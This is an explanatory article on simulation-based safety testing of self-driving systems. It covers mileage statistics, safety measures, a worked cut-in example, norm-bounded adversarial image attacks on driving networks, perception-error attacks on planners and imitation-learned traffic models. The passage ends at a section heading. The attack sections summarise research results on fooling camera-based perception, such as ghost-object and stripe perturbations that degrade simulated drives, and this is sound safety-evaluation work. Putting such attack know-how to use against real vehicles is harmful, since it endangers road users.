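# Searching for realistic failure scenarios in autonomous driving safety tests

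## What a scenario test does and what counts as an in-distribution failure

Scenario-based testing evaluates a self-driving system in simulation, before or alongside its use on public roads. Testers build a traffic situation, let the system drive through it, and record whether it crashes or comes close. A scenario is the complete setup for one test: the road, the weather, the starting positions, and what the other road users do over time. The vehicle the system drives is called the ego vehicle.

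*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) describes the number of scenarios a car might meet as "virtually infinite". A competent system handles most of them without incident, so testers search for scenarios that could plausibly occur in traffic and in which the system fails. In the adversarial-example method of machine learning, by contrast, an attacker takes one recorded input, such as a camera image, and looks for a harmful change within a small mathematical bound. A scenario search covers whole traffic situations, and the likelihood of each situation matters instead of the size of a change to an input.

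### Why road miles are a slow proof

The obvious alternative is to drive the car and count crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, worked out how much driving that would take. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a driverless fleet never has a fatal crash. To show with confidence C that its failure rate per mile is no higher than F, the fleet must drive

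n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

miles without a failure. With C at 95% and F at the human death rate, n comes to 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

That is the best case. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or (1.96 / 0.2)², because the relative error of a count shrinks only with the square root of the count. The fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Showing that the fleet is 20% safer than people, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes 11 billion miles. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at that time.

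Ten years later, Waymo is close to the smallest of these figures, 275 million miles. The robotaxi company, which grew out of Google's project, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Reaching 275 million would not be enough on its own, since Kalra and Paddock's first formula assumes no fatal crashes. In safety data that run to March 2026, Waymo still gives no separate comparison for fatal crashes because, it says, it has too few miles for statistical significance. The fleet was driving a little over 4 million miles a week that month, according to Waymo. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take about 42 years, which is a tenth of the 2016 estimate but still too long for anyone who must decide on a release this year.

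The road evidence is now strong for more common harms. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside comparison from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers in the same places. Detecting differences this large takes far fewer miles than detecting a 20% difference. The 2016 argument therefore still holds for deaths, but Waymo has driven enough miles that it largely no longer applies to the company's injury crashes.

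Miles accumulate only after the cars are on the road, and Waymo calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and judges readiness by other methods. The miles also combine data from many software versions. Waymo notes that they cover only surface streets in cities without appreciable snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars keep to pre-mapped urban roads. A developer with new software or a new city needs evidence about drives that nobody has made yet, so it needs a simulator.

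### One run, step by step

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, built a test that has all the usual parts. Six vehicles, one of them the ego vehicle, drive along about 2 km of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. A run goes like this:

1. The tester draws a scenario, X. Here X is a long list of numbers: where each car starts along the road and across its lane, the angle at which it points, its speed, and 404 weights of the neural network that drives the other five cars. Different weights give different drivers, some of whom change lanes or brake hard more often.
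2. The simulator places the cars and generates what the ego vehicle's sensors would register: a rendered camera image, and distances as a laser scanner (lidar) would measure them.
3. The system under test turns these inputs into steering and throttle commands.
4. The other cars choose their own actions from what is around them, which includes the ego vehicle.
5. The simulator moves everything forward by one time step. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the cars reach the end of the road or the ego vehicle hits something.
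6. From the record of the run the tester computes one number, the safety measure f(X). Lower means more dangerous. If f(X) is at or below a threshold γ, the run counts as a failure.

A scenario test runs in a closed loop, so the system's commands affect what it senses next. If the ego vehicle brakes, the car behind may brake too, and the next camera image is different. In an open-loop test, the tester plays recorded sensor data to the system and compares the system's commands with what a human driver did, so a bad command does not change what happens next.

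The tester uses only the system's inputs and outputs, treating the system as a black box. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Mathematicians can prove properties of small neural networks from their weights, but networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for that. Black-box testing also tests the whole system at once, which O'Kelly and colleagues favor because flaws often occur at the interfaces between components. Runs without failures add confidence, but no finite number of them proves that the system has no failures.

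The simulated drivers of O'Kelly and colleagues pick each action at random from a distribution that their network computes, so the same starting list can play out in more than one way. X therefore has to include those random draws as well as the starting list for f(X) to be a single number.

### Time to collision as the safety measure

The usual choice of f is the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion. For the ego vehicle and another vehicle i at time t,

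TTC_i(t) = − r_i(t) / ṙ_i(t)

where r_i is the distance between them and ṙ_i is the rate at which that distance changes, which is negative while they approach. A gap of 30 m that closes at 3 m/s gives 10 seconds. The safety measure f(X) is the smallest value that occurs with any vehicle at any moment of the run.

Scenario tests that look for crashes use a graded score because failures are rare, and a tester who learns only whether each run crashed has no guide to where to look next for most of the search. With a graded score, the tester can search near a run that scores 1 second rather than one that scores 10 seconds.

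But the details of f affect what counts as a failure. O'Kelly and colleagues measure from the centre of the ego vehicle to the edge of the other one, so a run that ends in a crash still has a time to collision above zero. A sideswipe scores lower than a front or rear collision because the side of a car is nearer to its centre. Their example videos include a crash and a near miss that both score 0.23, and another crash that scores 0.56. Their thresholds lie between 0.14 and 0.25, so a count of failures can include near misses and leave out crashes.

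Testers can also use the closest distance between two vehicles, or write the safety requirement as a formal rule and compute the margin by which the run meets or breaks it. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation in which two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

None of these measures assigns blame, and O'Kelly and colleagues leave it out deliberately. They describe a self-driving car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up behind it, with no further harm done. Any rule for deciding whether the car acted correctly needs exceptions, and people disagree about the exceptions. O'Kelly and colleagues instead ask how probable an accident is in ordinary traffic, but it is then difficult to define "ordinary".

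### Three meanings of "in distribution"

The base distribution, P0, is the probability model of ordinary driving conditions from which the tester draws X. In the highway test, the researchers learned the other drivers' behaviour from recordings of real traffic and chose the probability distributions for starting positions, angles and speeds themselves.

In this literature, an in-distribution failure is a failure in a scenario to which P0 gives non-negligible probability. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, assume that P0 is given and note that all failures are then in the modelled domain by definition. This is true even if P0 does not resemble real roads, because a search that samples from P0 can only find scenarios that P0 can generate.

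People may call a failure in-distribution in at least two other senses. They may mean that the scenario is probable in the real operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends the system to drive. Or they may mean that the scenario resembles the system's training data.

A stationary car shows how the three distributions can differ. In the highway test of O'Kelly and colleagues, every car starts at a speed between 10 and 20 m/s. A car that is standing still at the start of a run therefore has probability zero under P0, and no amount of sampling will produce one. On real urban highways, standing traffic is routine on working days. The training data may contain many queues if the developer collected it at rush hour, but none if it covers only free-flowing traffic. If the ego vehicle runs into the tail of a queue, the failure is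 in distribution for the road but out of distribution for the tester's model. When the system is a black box, the tester may have no way to find out whether the failure is in distribution for the training data.

The miles in Waymo's crash comparison include no appreciable snowfall, so a traffic model fitted only to those miles would give snow almost no probability. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon drive without a human specialist in Denver, where it snows every winter. Snow's place in the real domain will then depend on whether Waymo lets its cars drive in it.

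Judging whether a failure falls inside the operational design domain is awkward because the developer partly defines that domain. The domain also lists permitted conditions without saying how often each occurs, so judging whether a scenario is probable in the real domain requires traffic statistics as well. The list is also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues know of no method that defines such a domain completely, and they concede that it can be unclear whether a system fell short or the car had left its domain.

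Sinha and colleagues mention two remedies for a mismatch between the model and real road conditions: watching for unfamiliar conditions during deployment, and computing the highest failure probability over a family of models near P0. The second still requires someone to decide how far from P0 those models can be.

### Three tasks

Once f, γ and P0 are defined, testers can ask three questions, around which Corso and colleagues organise their survey. We write p0(x) for the probability density of scenario x under P0.

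Falsification is the search for any failure at all:

find x such that f(x) ≤ γ.

Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing scenario with the highest density:

x* = argmax p0(x) subject to f(x) ≤ γ.

Failure probability estimation asks how often a scenario drawn from P0 ends in failure:

p_γ = P0(f(X) ≤ γ) = E[1{f(X) ≤ γ}],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over scenarios drawn from P0.

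A successful falsification proves that the system can fail. In city traffic, this is almost no evidence that the system is unsafe, since another driver can always hit even a perfect car. Sinha and colleagues call it trivial to show that failures exist in that setting. The result is still useful to engineers, who get a concrete failure to examine. An unsuccessful search supports an even weaker conclusion, because another run might have found a failure.

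Knowing the most likely failure gives the engineer a reason to work on one problem before another. But failures are ranked by probability density at a single point, while the probability of a crash depends on the density across a whole region of scenarios. A somewhat less likely failure with a broad region of similar failures around it can therefore account for more crashes than the most likely failure, if that one is isolated.

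The failure probability comes closest to what a regulator wants, and Corso and colleagues tie it to acceptance and certification. The simplest way to estimate it is naive Monte Carlo, which draws scenarios from P0 and counts failures. O'Kelly and colleagues did this 1.3 million times for one driving system and got about 12 failures per million runs at γ = 0.14. Each run covered 2 km among five simulated neighbours, and a failure meant a very short time to collision. Comparing this rate with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would require knowing how often such runs occur on the road and how often such failures kill. Simulation also shares the mileage problem of road testing, since 1.3 million runs at this rate contain only about 16 failures.

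### A worked example: the cut-in

A case small enough to compute by hand makes these ideas easier to follow. All its numbers are invented.

The ego vehicle is driving on a highway when another car cuts in ahead of it. The gap at that moment is g and the other car is slower by v, the closing speed. Under the base distribution,

g ~ Normal(30 m, 6 m) and v ~ Normal(3 m/s, 2 m/s),

where the first number is the mean and the second the standard deviation, and the two are independent. The ego vehicle reacts after 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s², while the other car holds its speed.

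During the reaction time the gap shrinks by 0.5v. Braking then takes v/6 seconds to remove the speed difference, at an average closing speed of v/2, and this uses up another v²/12. A collision follows if

g < 0.5v + v²/12.

In the general notation, the scenario is X = (g, v). The safety measure can be the gap that remains once the speeds match, f(X) = g − 0.5v − v²/12, with γ = 0. If v is negative, the other car is pulling away, so there is no collision.

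In an average cut-in, with g = 30 and v = 3, the ego vehicle needs 2.25 m and has 27.75 m to spare. Failures occur well away from this average, when a small gap coincides with a high closing speed.

The example also shows how time to collision can be misleading. A cut-in at 9 m with a closing speed of 9 m/s and one at 3 m with a closing speed of 3 m/s both have a time to collision of 1 second at the moment of the cut-in. The first ends in a crash because the car needs 11.25 m to avoid one, while the second needs only 2.25 m and ends with 75 cm left.

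In this example, falsification means finding any pair (g, v) that satisfies the inequality. The most likely failure is the one of those pairs with the highest density, and the failure probability is the share of all cut-ins that satisfy the inequality. To get a failure rate per mile, the tester would have to multiply that share by the number of cut-ins per mile, which the model does not include.

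P0 is open to question even in this example. Normal curves never reach zero, so the model gives a positive density to a closing speed of 40 m/s, more than 18 standard deviations above the mean. A crash at that speed is technically inside the modelled domain, which is why the definition of an in-distribution failure requires non-negligible probability. The assumption that gap and closing speed are independent is more serious. If real drivers leave more room when they are much slower than the car behind, small gaps and high closing speeds coincide less often than the model predicts, and it overstates the danger. The model understates the danger if drivers who misjudge speed also misjudge distance, because small gaps and high closing speeds then coincide more often.

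## Small perturbations of a single data point

The adversarial-example method starts from one recorded input, so the tester does not need a base distribution describing how often such inputs occur in traffic. However, the result holds only for inputs very close to that recording, and much of the debate about the method concerns how far such results generalise.

### The bounded problem

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, state the problem in roughly this form:

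maximise L(h(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the recorded input, h is the network and y is the correct label. The loss L grows as the network's output moves away from the label, so high values are bad, whereas low values of the safety measure f are bad. The change δ can go in any direction, but its size, measured by a norm, must not exceed ε. The inputs within this limit form a "ball" around x. The label is the same everywhere in the ball, so if x shows a stop sign, the correct answer for every image in the ball is "stop sign".

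The norm determines which changes count as small. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images. Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with brightness levels from 0 to 255. An L∞ limit of 8 allows all 10,000 pixels to shift by 8 levels, which a person would hardly notice. The L2 size of that change is 8 × √10,000 = 800. An L2 limit of 800 allows the same faint change, but it also allows nine pixels to change from black to white.

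Finding a bad δ is much easier than proving that none exists. A search usually follows the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves δ back into the ball whenever it leaves. If the search finds nothing, a bad δ may still exist, because the loss can have many separate peaks and the search may have reached a lower one. A proof has to establish an upper bound on the loss over the whole ball, which is generally infeasible for large networks.

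Scenario testing and the search for adversarial examples both look for inputs that make a system fail. According to Sinha and colleagues, they differ mainly in where they search. Adversarial examples typically come from a ball around one point of a data set, while falsification, the search for failing scenarios, considers all in-distribution cases.

### A ball around one cut-in

The cut-in from the previous section shows what each domain contains. Suppose a fleet has recorded a cut-in with a gap of 12 m and a closing speed of 6 m/s. The ego vehicle needs 0.5 × 6 + 6²/12 = 6 m, so it stops closing in with 6 m to spare. The tester now allows the gap to change by up to 1 m and the closing speed by up to 0.5 m/s. Metres and metres per second have no common scale, so the tester divides each change by its own limit and requires that the larger of the two ratios stay at or below 1:

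max(|Δg| / 1 m, |Δv| / 0.5 m/s) ≤ 1.

This is a rescaled L∞ ball, and on a chart of gap against closing speed it is a rectangle.

A smaller gap or a higher closing speed always makes the outcome worse, so the worst point of the rectangle is the corner with a gap of 11 m and a closing speed of 6.5 m/s. There the car needs 3.25 + 3.52 = 6.77 m and still has 4.2 m left, which proves that no cut-in in the rectangle causes a crash. The tester could stretch the rectangle by a factor of 3.3 in both directions before its worst corner, at about 8.7 m and 7.65 m/s, became a crash. For a neural network, checking one corner is generally not enough, because the network's output can rise and fall many times within a small region.

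The proof does not cover cut-ins outside the rectangle, and one at 9 m and 9 m/s still ends in a crash. Under the invented base distribution, only about one cut-in in 10,000 falls inside the original rectangle, since a 12 m gap is already rare. Moving the rectangle to the average cut-in, at 30 m and 3 m/s, would raise the share to 2.6%, but there was already no doubt that the car would avoid a collision in those cases.

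### Does the label stay the same?

O'Kelly and colleagues question two assumptions behind work on bounded perturbations. One is that the label does not change inside the ball. The other is that the balls together cover a meaningful share of the inputs the network could receive.

The first assumption seems safe for faint pixel changes, since a stop sign is still a stop sign when each pixel shifts by 4 levels out of 255. The objection of O'Kelly and colleagues applies to changes in the world that the camera records. If the car in front is closer, the image and the correct response both change, so a network that gives the same answer to the two images may be dangerously insensitive. Scenario tests avoid this problem by running the simulation again for every setting. In the cut-in, the braking calculation determines whether the point at 11 m and 6.5 m/s is safe, so nobody has to label it in advance.

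Larger image changes fall in between, and for them the assumption rests on human judgement. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected 38 kinds of image change from the literature and kept 32. They removed rotations, for example, because a strong rotation turns the road upside down, and even a person could not then give a valid driving command. They set the maximum strength of each remaining change by increasing it until they could no longer understand the scene, then going back one step.

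"Translate", one of the changes they kept, shows how difficult this judgement is. It moves the whole image in one direction, and with it a lane-keeping network completed only 20% of its runs in one simulator. Such a network infers the car's position in the lane from the image, so it should steer differently if the lane appears further to the left. Some of these failures may therefore be correct responses to the shifted image. They are still failures of the vehicle, and a loose camera mount could cause them on the road, but they are not evidence that the network is unstable.

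### How much of the input space do the balls cover?

The second assumption fails badly if coverage means volume. When a car moves forward, a white lane marking shifts by a few pixels, and the pixels along its edge change from nearly white to the grey of the asphalt. This change is far larger than 8 levels, so the next video frame lies outside the L∞ ball around the current one.

Scenarios with many parameters also need too many boxes to check. Two numbers describe the cut-in, and a few hundred rectangles would cover all of its plausible values. The highway test of O'Kelly and colleagues has 24 numbers for the starting conditions alone, four for each of six cars. If ten intervals were enough for each number, covering them all would take 10²⁴ boxes. A computer that checked a billion boxes per second would need about 30 million years, and this leaves out the 404 numbers that describe how the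 other drivers behave. O'Kelly and colleagues conclude that the combinatorial nature of the problem casts serious doubt on any claim of coverage.

A tester may not need to fill the space if the recorded points are a random sample of real driving. If 1,000 randomly chosen images all have a safe ball around them, the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to miles gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of images from the same source lack one. This bound has the same weakness as counting miles, however, because it still allows many exceptions. A camera that records 20 images per second produces 72,000 in an hour, and 0.3% of those is 216. The bound also applies only to single images, while a crash develops over many.

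### Attacks on perception

Most attack research measures the effect on perception, the component that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) re-examined several well-known attacks in this way. One target was the network that estimates the distance to the car in front in OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system with open source code. The researchers altered only the part of each recorded video frame that shows that car and compared the estimates before and after.

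Random noise had little effect, with an average error of at most 0.30 m at every range. The most effective optimised attack produced an average error of 34.45 m when the car in front was within 20 m, and between 8 and 9 m at longer ranges. The 34 m error is almost certainly an overestimate of the distance, because an underestimate that large would place the car behind the camera. Chen and colleagues suggest that nearby cars are more vulnerable because they fill more of the image, which gives the attack more pixels to use.

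The order reversed in the other test, in which a standard object detector looked for stop signs. Random noise lowered a common accuracy score to 70%, while the attack that had been strongest in the distance test left it at 95%. An optimised search that does less damage than random noise has either missed the worst case or worked under a tighter limit. An attack that does little damage is therefore weak evidence that a network is robust.

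A defence can also cause larger errors than the attack. Randomly resizing and padding the images cut the worst distance error for nearby cars from 34.45 m to 5.04 m. For cars 60 to 80 m away, the same treatment produced an average error of about 21 m, compared with 8.49 m from the attack alone.

Chen and colleagues ran these tests on recordings, so the errors could not make a car brake late or hit anything. Li and colleagues write that errors in an AI component do not necessarily affect the whole system, a difference they call the "AI-to-system semantic gap". If a vehicle combines its cameras with radar or lidar and averages over many frames, a single bad estimate has little effect. But in closed loop, an early mistake can put the car in a position where the next mistake is worse. Testers cannot tell from recorded video which of these will happen.

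### Attacks in a closed loop

In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on driving itself. They ran two published driving networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the simulator CARLA on one 1,130 m route with dense traffic. The attacks altered the camera images at intervals of 1, 4 or 11 frames, but not the data from other sensors. The simulated attacker had no access to the driving networks and could not query them.

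The outcome is a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, a collision with another vehicle by 0.6, and running a red light by 0.7. Transfuser scored 100 without an attack. Interfuser scored 74.24 because its cautious safety controller stopped so often that it ran out of time.

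Only one of the three attacks respects a norm bound. It adds the appearance of objects that are not there, and no pixel value changes by more than 4 or 8 levels. These are the driving scores under that attack:

| Network and score without attack | Limit (levels) | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, 100 | 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60 |
| Transfuser, 100 | 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 |
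| Interfuser, 74.2 | 4 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| Interfuser, 74.2 | 8 | 50 | 35 | 42 |

Changing one frame in four, in a way few people would notice, cut the score by 99%, to 1.1. A faint perturbation can therefore ruin a drive, at least for this network on this route.

The numbers do not measure the worst case inside the ball. The ball of size 8 contains the ball of size 4, so its worst perturbation must be at least as harmful. Yet when the attack altered every fourth frame, Transfuser scored far better under the larger limit. The attack is designed to confuse object detectors in general, and whether it causes a crash depends on what the car is approaching. Each entry also seems to come from a single run. A completed route with one vehicle collision scores exactly 60, and with one route and one run, that collision can be due to chance.

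A car can also score low without crashing, by barely moving. The other two attacks imitate physical interference with a camera, one by blurring the image and the other by adding coloured stripes. With the strongest stripes on every frame, Transfuser committed no infractions but scored 0.263 because it completed only 0.263% of the route, about 3 m. Under continuous blur, it scored 0.13 after many infractions. Interfuser scored a perfect 100 under three settings of the stripe attack, better than with clean images, probably because slowness was the only reason its clean run had failed.

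Sahu and colleagues also checked whether a standard outlier test could detect the altered images. It partly separated blurred images from clean ones but could not separate images with faint ghost objects or stripes. An image can therefore be very close to the training data by this kind of test and still have almost no chance of coming from a working camera. A norm measures only how close an image is to recorded data, not how likely it is to occur in traffic.

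### Errors that a detector might really make

Some researchers change the list of detected objects instead of the image. The planner, which chooses the car's path, receives this list as positions, headings and speeds, so a tester can compare the changes directly with mistakes that real detectors make.

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, turned the bounded problem around. They did not fix the size of the change and maximise the harm. They required harm, and then looked for the best perception that still led to it:

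maximise m(ŷ, y) subject to r(τ) < 0.

Here y is the true sequence of scenes, ŷ is what the planner receives, and m is a standard score for detector quality. The number r(τ) is negative when the resulting drive τ breaks a driving rule, such as the rule against collisions.

The team tested two planners in five staged situations. They first made the planners robust to ordinary mistakes by tuning them until 100 random draws of typical detector errors caused no collision in any situation. The search still found harmful errors, most of which scored above the 99th percentile of the real detector's scores on recorded street scenes. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the planner crashed after missing only one of 384 detections. In the remaining detections, positions were off by 12 cm on average and headings by about 3 degrees. Following another car was much harder to disrupt, and a comparable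 search still needed 63 missed detections out of 473.

This does not contradict the tuning, because a hundred runs without a collision show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3% of typical error patterns cause one. It is harder to determine how often the harmful patterns would occur. Sadeghi and colleagues had a perception-error model, which gives the probability of each detector output given what is really there. Under this model, the harmful patterns were more likely than 95% to 99% of real detector outputs.

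The caution about ranking failures by their density at a single point applies to this result too, especially when a pattern contains many separate errors. Suppose a detector makes 100 independent errors, each drawn from a normal distribution. The most likely single pattern has no error at all, and its density is about e⁵⁰ times that of a typical pattern. Yet a detector would practically never produce it, because the region around it is tiny compared with the rest of the space of possible patterns. The harmful patterns resemble this case because vehicles that played no part in the collision were generally perceived perfectly. This raises the likelihood of the whole pattern, but no real detector is that accurate about everything at once.

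Sadeghi and colleagues tested the size of the harmful regions by adding random changes to the patterns they had found. The collisions disappeared quickly, while the perception score stayed high for longer. The failures are therefore fairly isolated and surrounded by harmless inputs of similar quality. Calculating the probability of failure would require adding up the density over all harmful regions, including those that no search has found, which the researchers say is impossible in practice. They therefore cannot show whether the total is above or below a given safety limit. They still consider the patterns useful for debugging because some expose recognisable weaknesses in the planner.

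Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *EMPERROR*, put the error model inside the search. They trained a neural network to imitate the mistakes of a particular detector, including phantom objects and double detections, given the true scene. A set of hidden numbers z controls which mistakes it produces, and for each scene the model gives every such number a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The search may move each number by at most κ standard deviations:

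|z − μ| ≤ κσ, with κ equal to 1, 2 or 3.

Formally, this is again a norm-bounded search, but the ball now surrounds the most typical detector output for the scene and is wide in the directions where the real detector's output varies.

The test used recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public data set of 20-second drives, and a planner trained on human driving. With the most typical errors of one detector, the planned path hit another object within three seconds in 3.36% of scenes. The search raised this rate to 4.47% at κ = 1, 5.27% at κ = 2 and 6.20% at κ = 3, an increase of up to 85%. The harmful errors often made the car brake suddenly or accelerate in standing traffic. They were similar in overall size to real errors, or smaller.

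The 6.20% is the share of scenes in which the planned path collided after a deliberate search for a bad error. It is not a crash rate, because the chance of meeting that error on the road may be small. The test was also open loop, so the car could not correct its plan half a second later. The bound still permits very unlikely combinations. The probability that one number is at least three standard deviations from its mean is 0.27%, but the probability that ten independent numbers are all that far out is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶, and κ = 3 permits patterns at the edge of that region. Hanselmann and colleagues therefore add a penalty for unlikely combinations to the quantity they maximise.

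### Noise, darkness, fog and snow

Natural image changes, such as those from weather or sensor noise, occur without an attacker and are usually much larger than norm-bounded perturbations. For example, random noise with a standard deviation of 50 brightness levels would change about 87% of pixel values by more than 8 levels.

Some driving networks cope with noise of this size. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) applied each of eight changes to 1,996 real driving clips: four levels of noise, darkening, brightening, and two densities of fog. They tested Alpamayo R1, a network with 10 billion parameters that plans a path and explains it in writing. They called a noise level safe if the path's average error, compared with the recorded drive, grew by less than 15%.

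Across all clips, the safe limit was a standard deviation of 50. For passing, right turns, intersections and stop signals, it was 70, the highest level tested. For steering slightly to the right around an obstacle, it was only 30, but that figure comes from seven clips. The differences between the larger groups are also uncertain. For lane keeping, the 95% interval for the safe limit runs from 10 to 70, the entire range tested.

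Tolerance to noise also predicted the severity of failures poorly. When the written explanation changed, path deviations were very large in 11.8% of stop-signal cases and 2.9% of lane-keeping cases, although stop signals had the looser noise limit. Priyadershi and Frtunikj had no collision data, so they describe these deviations as a stand-in for severity.

The fixed label is a problem here too, because the researchers compared every path with the one driven in the original, clear conditions. A careful driver slows down in fog, but a network that did the same would depart from the recorded path and so have a larger error.

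Lambertenghi and colleagues measured how image changes affect driving. They trained a small lane-keeping network separately for each of two simulators and tested every image change at five strengths on ten roads. Without changes, both versions completed every run. With a snow overlay, the completion rate fell to 30% in the first simulator and 96% in the second. With altered contrast, it fell to 90% in the first and 52% in the second. These results therefore depend heavily on the simulator and the network's training, so testers cannot apply one system's ranking of dangerous image changes to another.

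Their component test supports the same caution. The snow overlay barely affected a different network, which assigns every pixel to a category such as road or vehicle, but scattered bright and dark pixels cut its accuracy score from 0.66 to 0.41. The lane-keeping networks almost never failed under those scattered pixels. The component and driving tests used different networks, so they cannot show how an error in one component leads to a crash.

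Training on altered images seemed to help in simulated weather that was not in the network's training data. The share of completed runs rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 42% to 78% in rain. It also rose in clear weather, from 64% to 78%, which suggests that part of the gain came from having more driving data.

These tests do not use the traffic statistics needed to tell whether a failure in fog is in-distribution. With those statistics, the tester can include fog in P0 and search over it together with the traffic.

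### What a bounded test can offer

An attacker may choose a change that ordinary traffic would never produce. A failure probability averages over the base distribution P0, so it gives such a change no weight. A security test should determine whether any change the attacker can make is harmful, which calls for a search for the worst case within a fixed set of changes.

It is less clear whether a norm ball is the right set. Li and colleagues note that pixel-by-pixel changes are not feasible as physical attacks, because no one outside the car can control each pixel separately. Physical attacks use objects, paint or light, which can change one part of the image a lot and leave the rest untouched. The norm ball fits an attacker who can alter the digital image between the camera and the network, which is a real but fairly narrow threat. The lowest score in the tests by Sahu and colleagues came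 from a blur that no small norm ball would contain.

Bounded tests are also useful when there is no attacker, because testers can sometimes prove a local property, as with the rectangle of cut-ins, and the proof holds for any P0. O'Kelly and colleagues count verified subsystems as evidence that a car should drive safely even if real traffic differs from the estimated distribution.

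## Modelling ordinary traffic

Testers need a base distribution to say that a failure is likely or how often failures occur. O'Kelly and colleagues write that their failure probability is meaningful only if testers can estimate this distribution, P0, including the behaviour of human drivers. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) call learning such a distribution a "challenging open problem". They consider it worthwhile because the full range of what human drivers could physically do includes many crashes that would almost never happen on a real road.

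### The highway model of 2018

The base distribution for the six cars on Interstate 80 uses formulas for the starting conditions and a neural network for the driving. Each starting value follows a Beta(2,2) distribution stretched over a chosen range. Before stretching, its density on the interval from 0 to 1 is 6u(1 − u), which peaks in the middle and falls to zero at both ends.

| Starting value for each car | Range | Standard deviation |
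|---|---|---|
| Position along the road | 80 to 120 m | 8.9 m |
| Distance from the lane centre | −25 to 25 cm | 11 cm |
| Heading, relative to straight ahead | −3.6° to 3.6° | 1.6° |
| Speed | 10 to 20 m/s | 2.2 m/s |

O'Kelly and colleagues assumed these distributions, which set each car's speed independently of the others. The starting speeds of any given pair of cars therefore differ by more than 5 m/s in about 12% of runs, although all six cars start within the same 40 m of road. Drivers that close together usually match speeds better than this, at least within a lane, so the model probably starts too many runs in a dangerous state.

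The network that drives the other cars receives about 50 numbers at each step, including the car's size and speed, its position in the lane, and the distances and closing speeds measured by 20 simulated lidar beams. It has two hidden layers, of 200 and 100 units. Its four outputs are a mean and a variance for throttle and the same for steering, and the simulator draws the car's action from the two normal distributions they define. Each output has a weight for each of the 100 units in the last hidden layer, plus a constant. These 4 × 101 = 404 weights form part of every scenario.

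### Learning to drive from recordings

The researchers trained this network by imitation learning, meaning that it learned to act from records of what people did. The records came from NGSIM, a collection of highway traffic videos from the US Department of Transportation.

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict the driver's next action from a recorded situation. This works while the simulated car stays in situations like the recorded ones, but small errors can take it out of them. If a cloned driver holds a heading half a degree off at 15 m/s, the car drifts sideways by 13 cm every second and is more than a metre out of position after eight seconds. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 90 cm on each side, so by then it is over the line. Human drivers correct much earlier, so the recordings contain few cars in that position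 and the network has learned little about what to do there. Its next errors are likely to be larger, and an open-loop test would miss this drift.

O'Kelly and colleagues used generative adversarial imitation learning instead, which trains two networks against each other. The discriminator receives a situation and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from a real recording. The driver network drives in simulation and earns a reward of

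−log(1 − D)

at each step. An action that the discriminator rates as 50% likely to be real earns 0.69, and one that it rates at 90% earns 2.3. The discriminator keeps training too, so it learns to pick up the differences that remain. Because the driver network practises in simulation, it reaches positions that the recordings lack. It earns little there, which gives it a reason to return to familiar driving. Whether it returns the way a person would is another matter, since there are few recordings of people in those positions to compare it with.

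A single trained network gives only one style of driving. To get a distribution of styles, the researchers trained an ensemble of networks and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the networks' last-layer weights. The covariance matrix for 404 weights has 81,810 distinct entries, and the ensemble had fewer than 404 members, so the researchers used a fitting method that sets most of the direct links between pairs of weights to zero.

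The spread of the fitted weights measures how much the trained networks differ from one another, which may not match how much real drivers differ. If training always produces a similar average driver, the spread will be narrow even if real drivers vary widely. The simulator also draws one set of weights per run and uses it for all five other cars, so a single run can't mix abrupt and smooth drivers.

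### Traffic that reacts as a group

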